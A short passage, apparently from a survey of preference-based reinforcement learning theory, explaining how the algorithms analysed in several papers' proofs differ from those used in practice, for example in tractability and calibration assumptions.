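The algorithms in the proofs also differ from the ones people run. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm searches all pairs of policies, including policies with memory, which is feasible only for tiny problems. Zhan and colleagues say their pessimistic planning step is computationally hard in general, and suggest replacing the strict confidence set with a penalty. Nabail and colleagues prove a regret bound for models with well-calibrated uncertainty, but their experiments use ensembles of neural networks, which may not be well calibrated.
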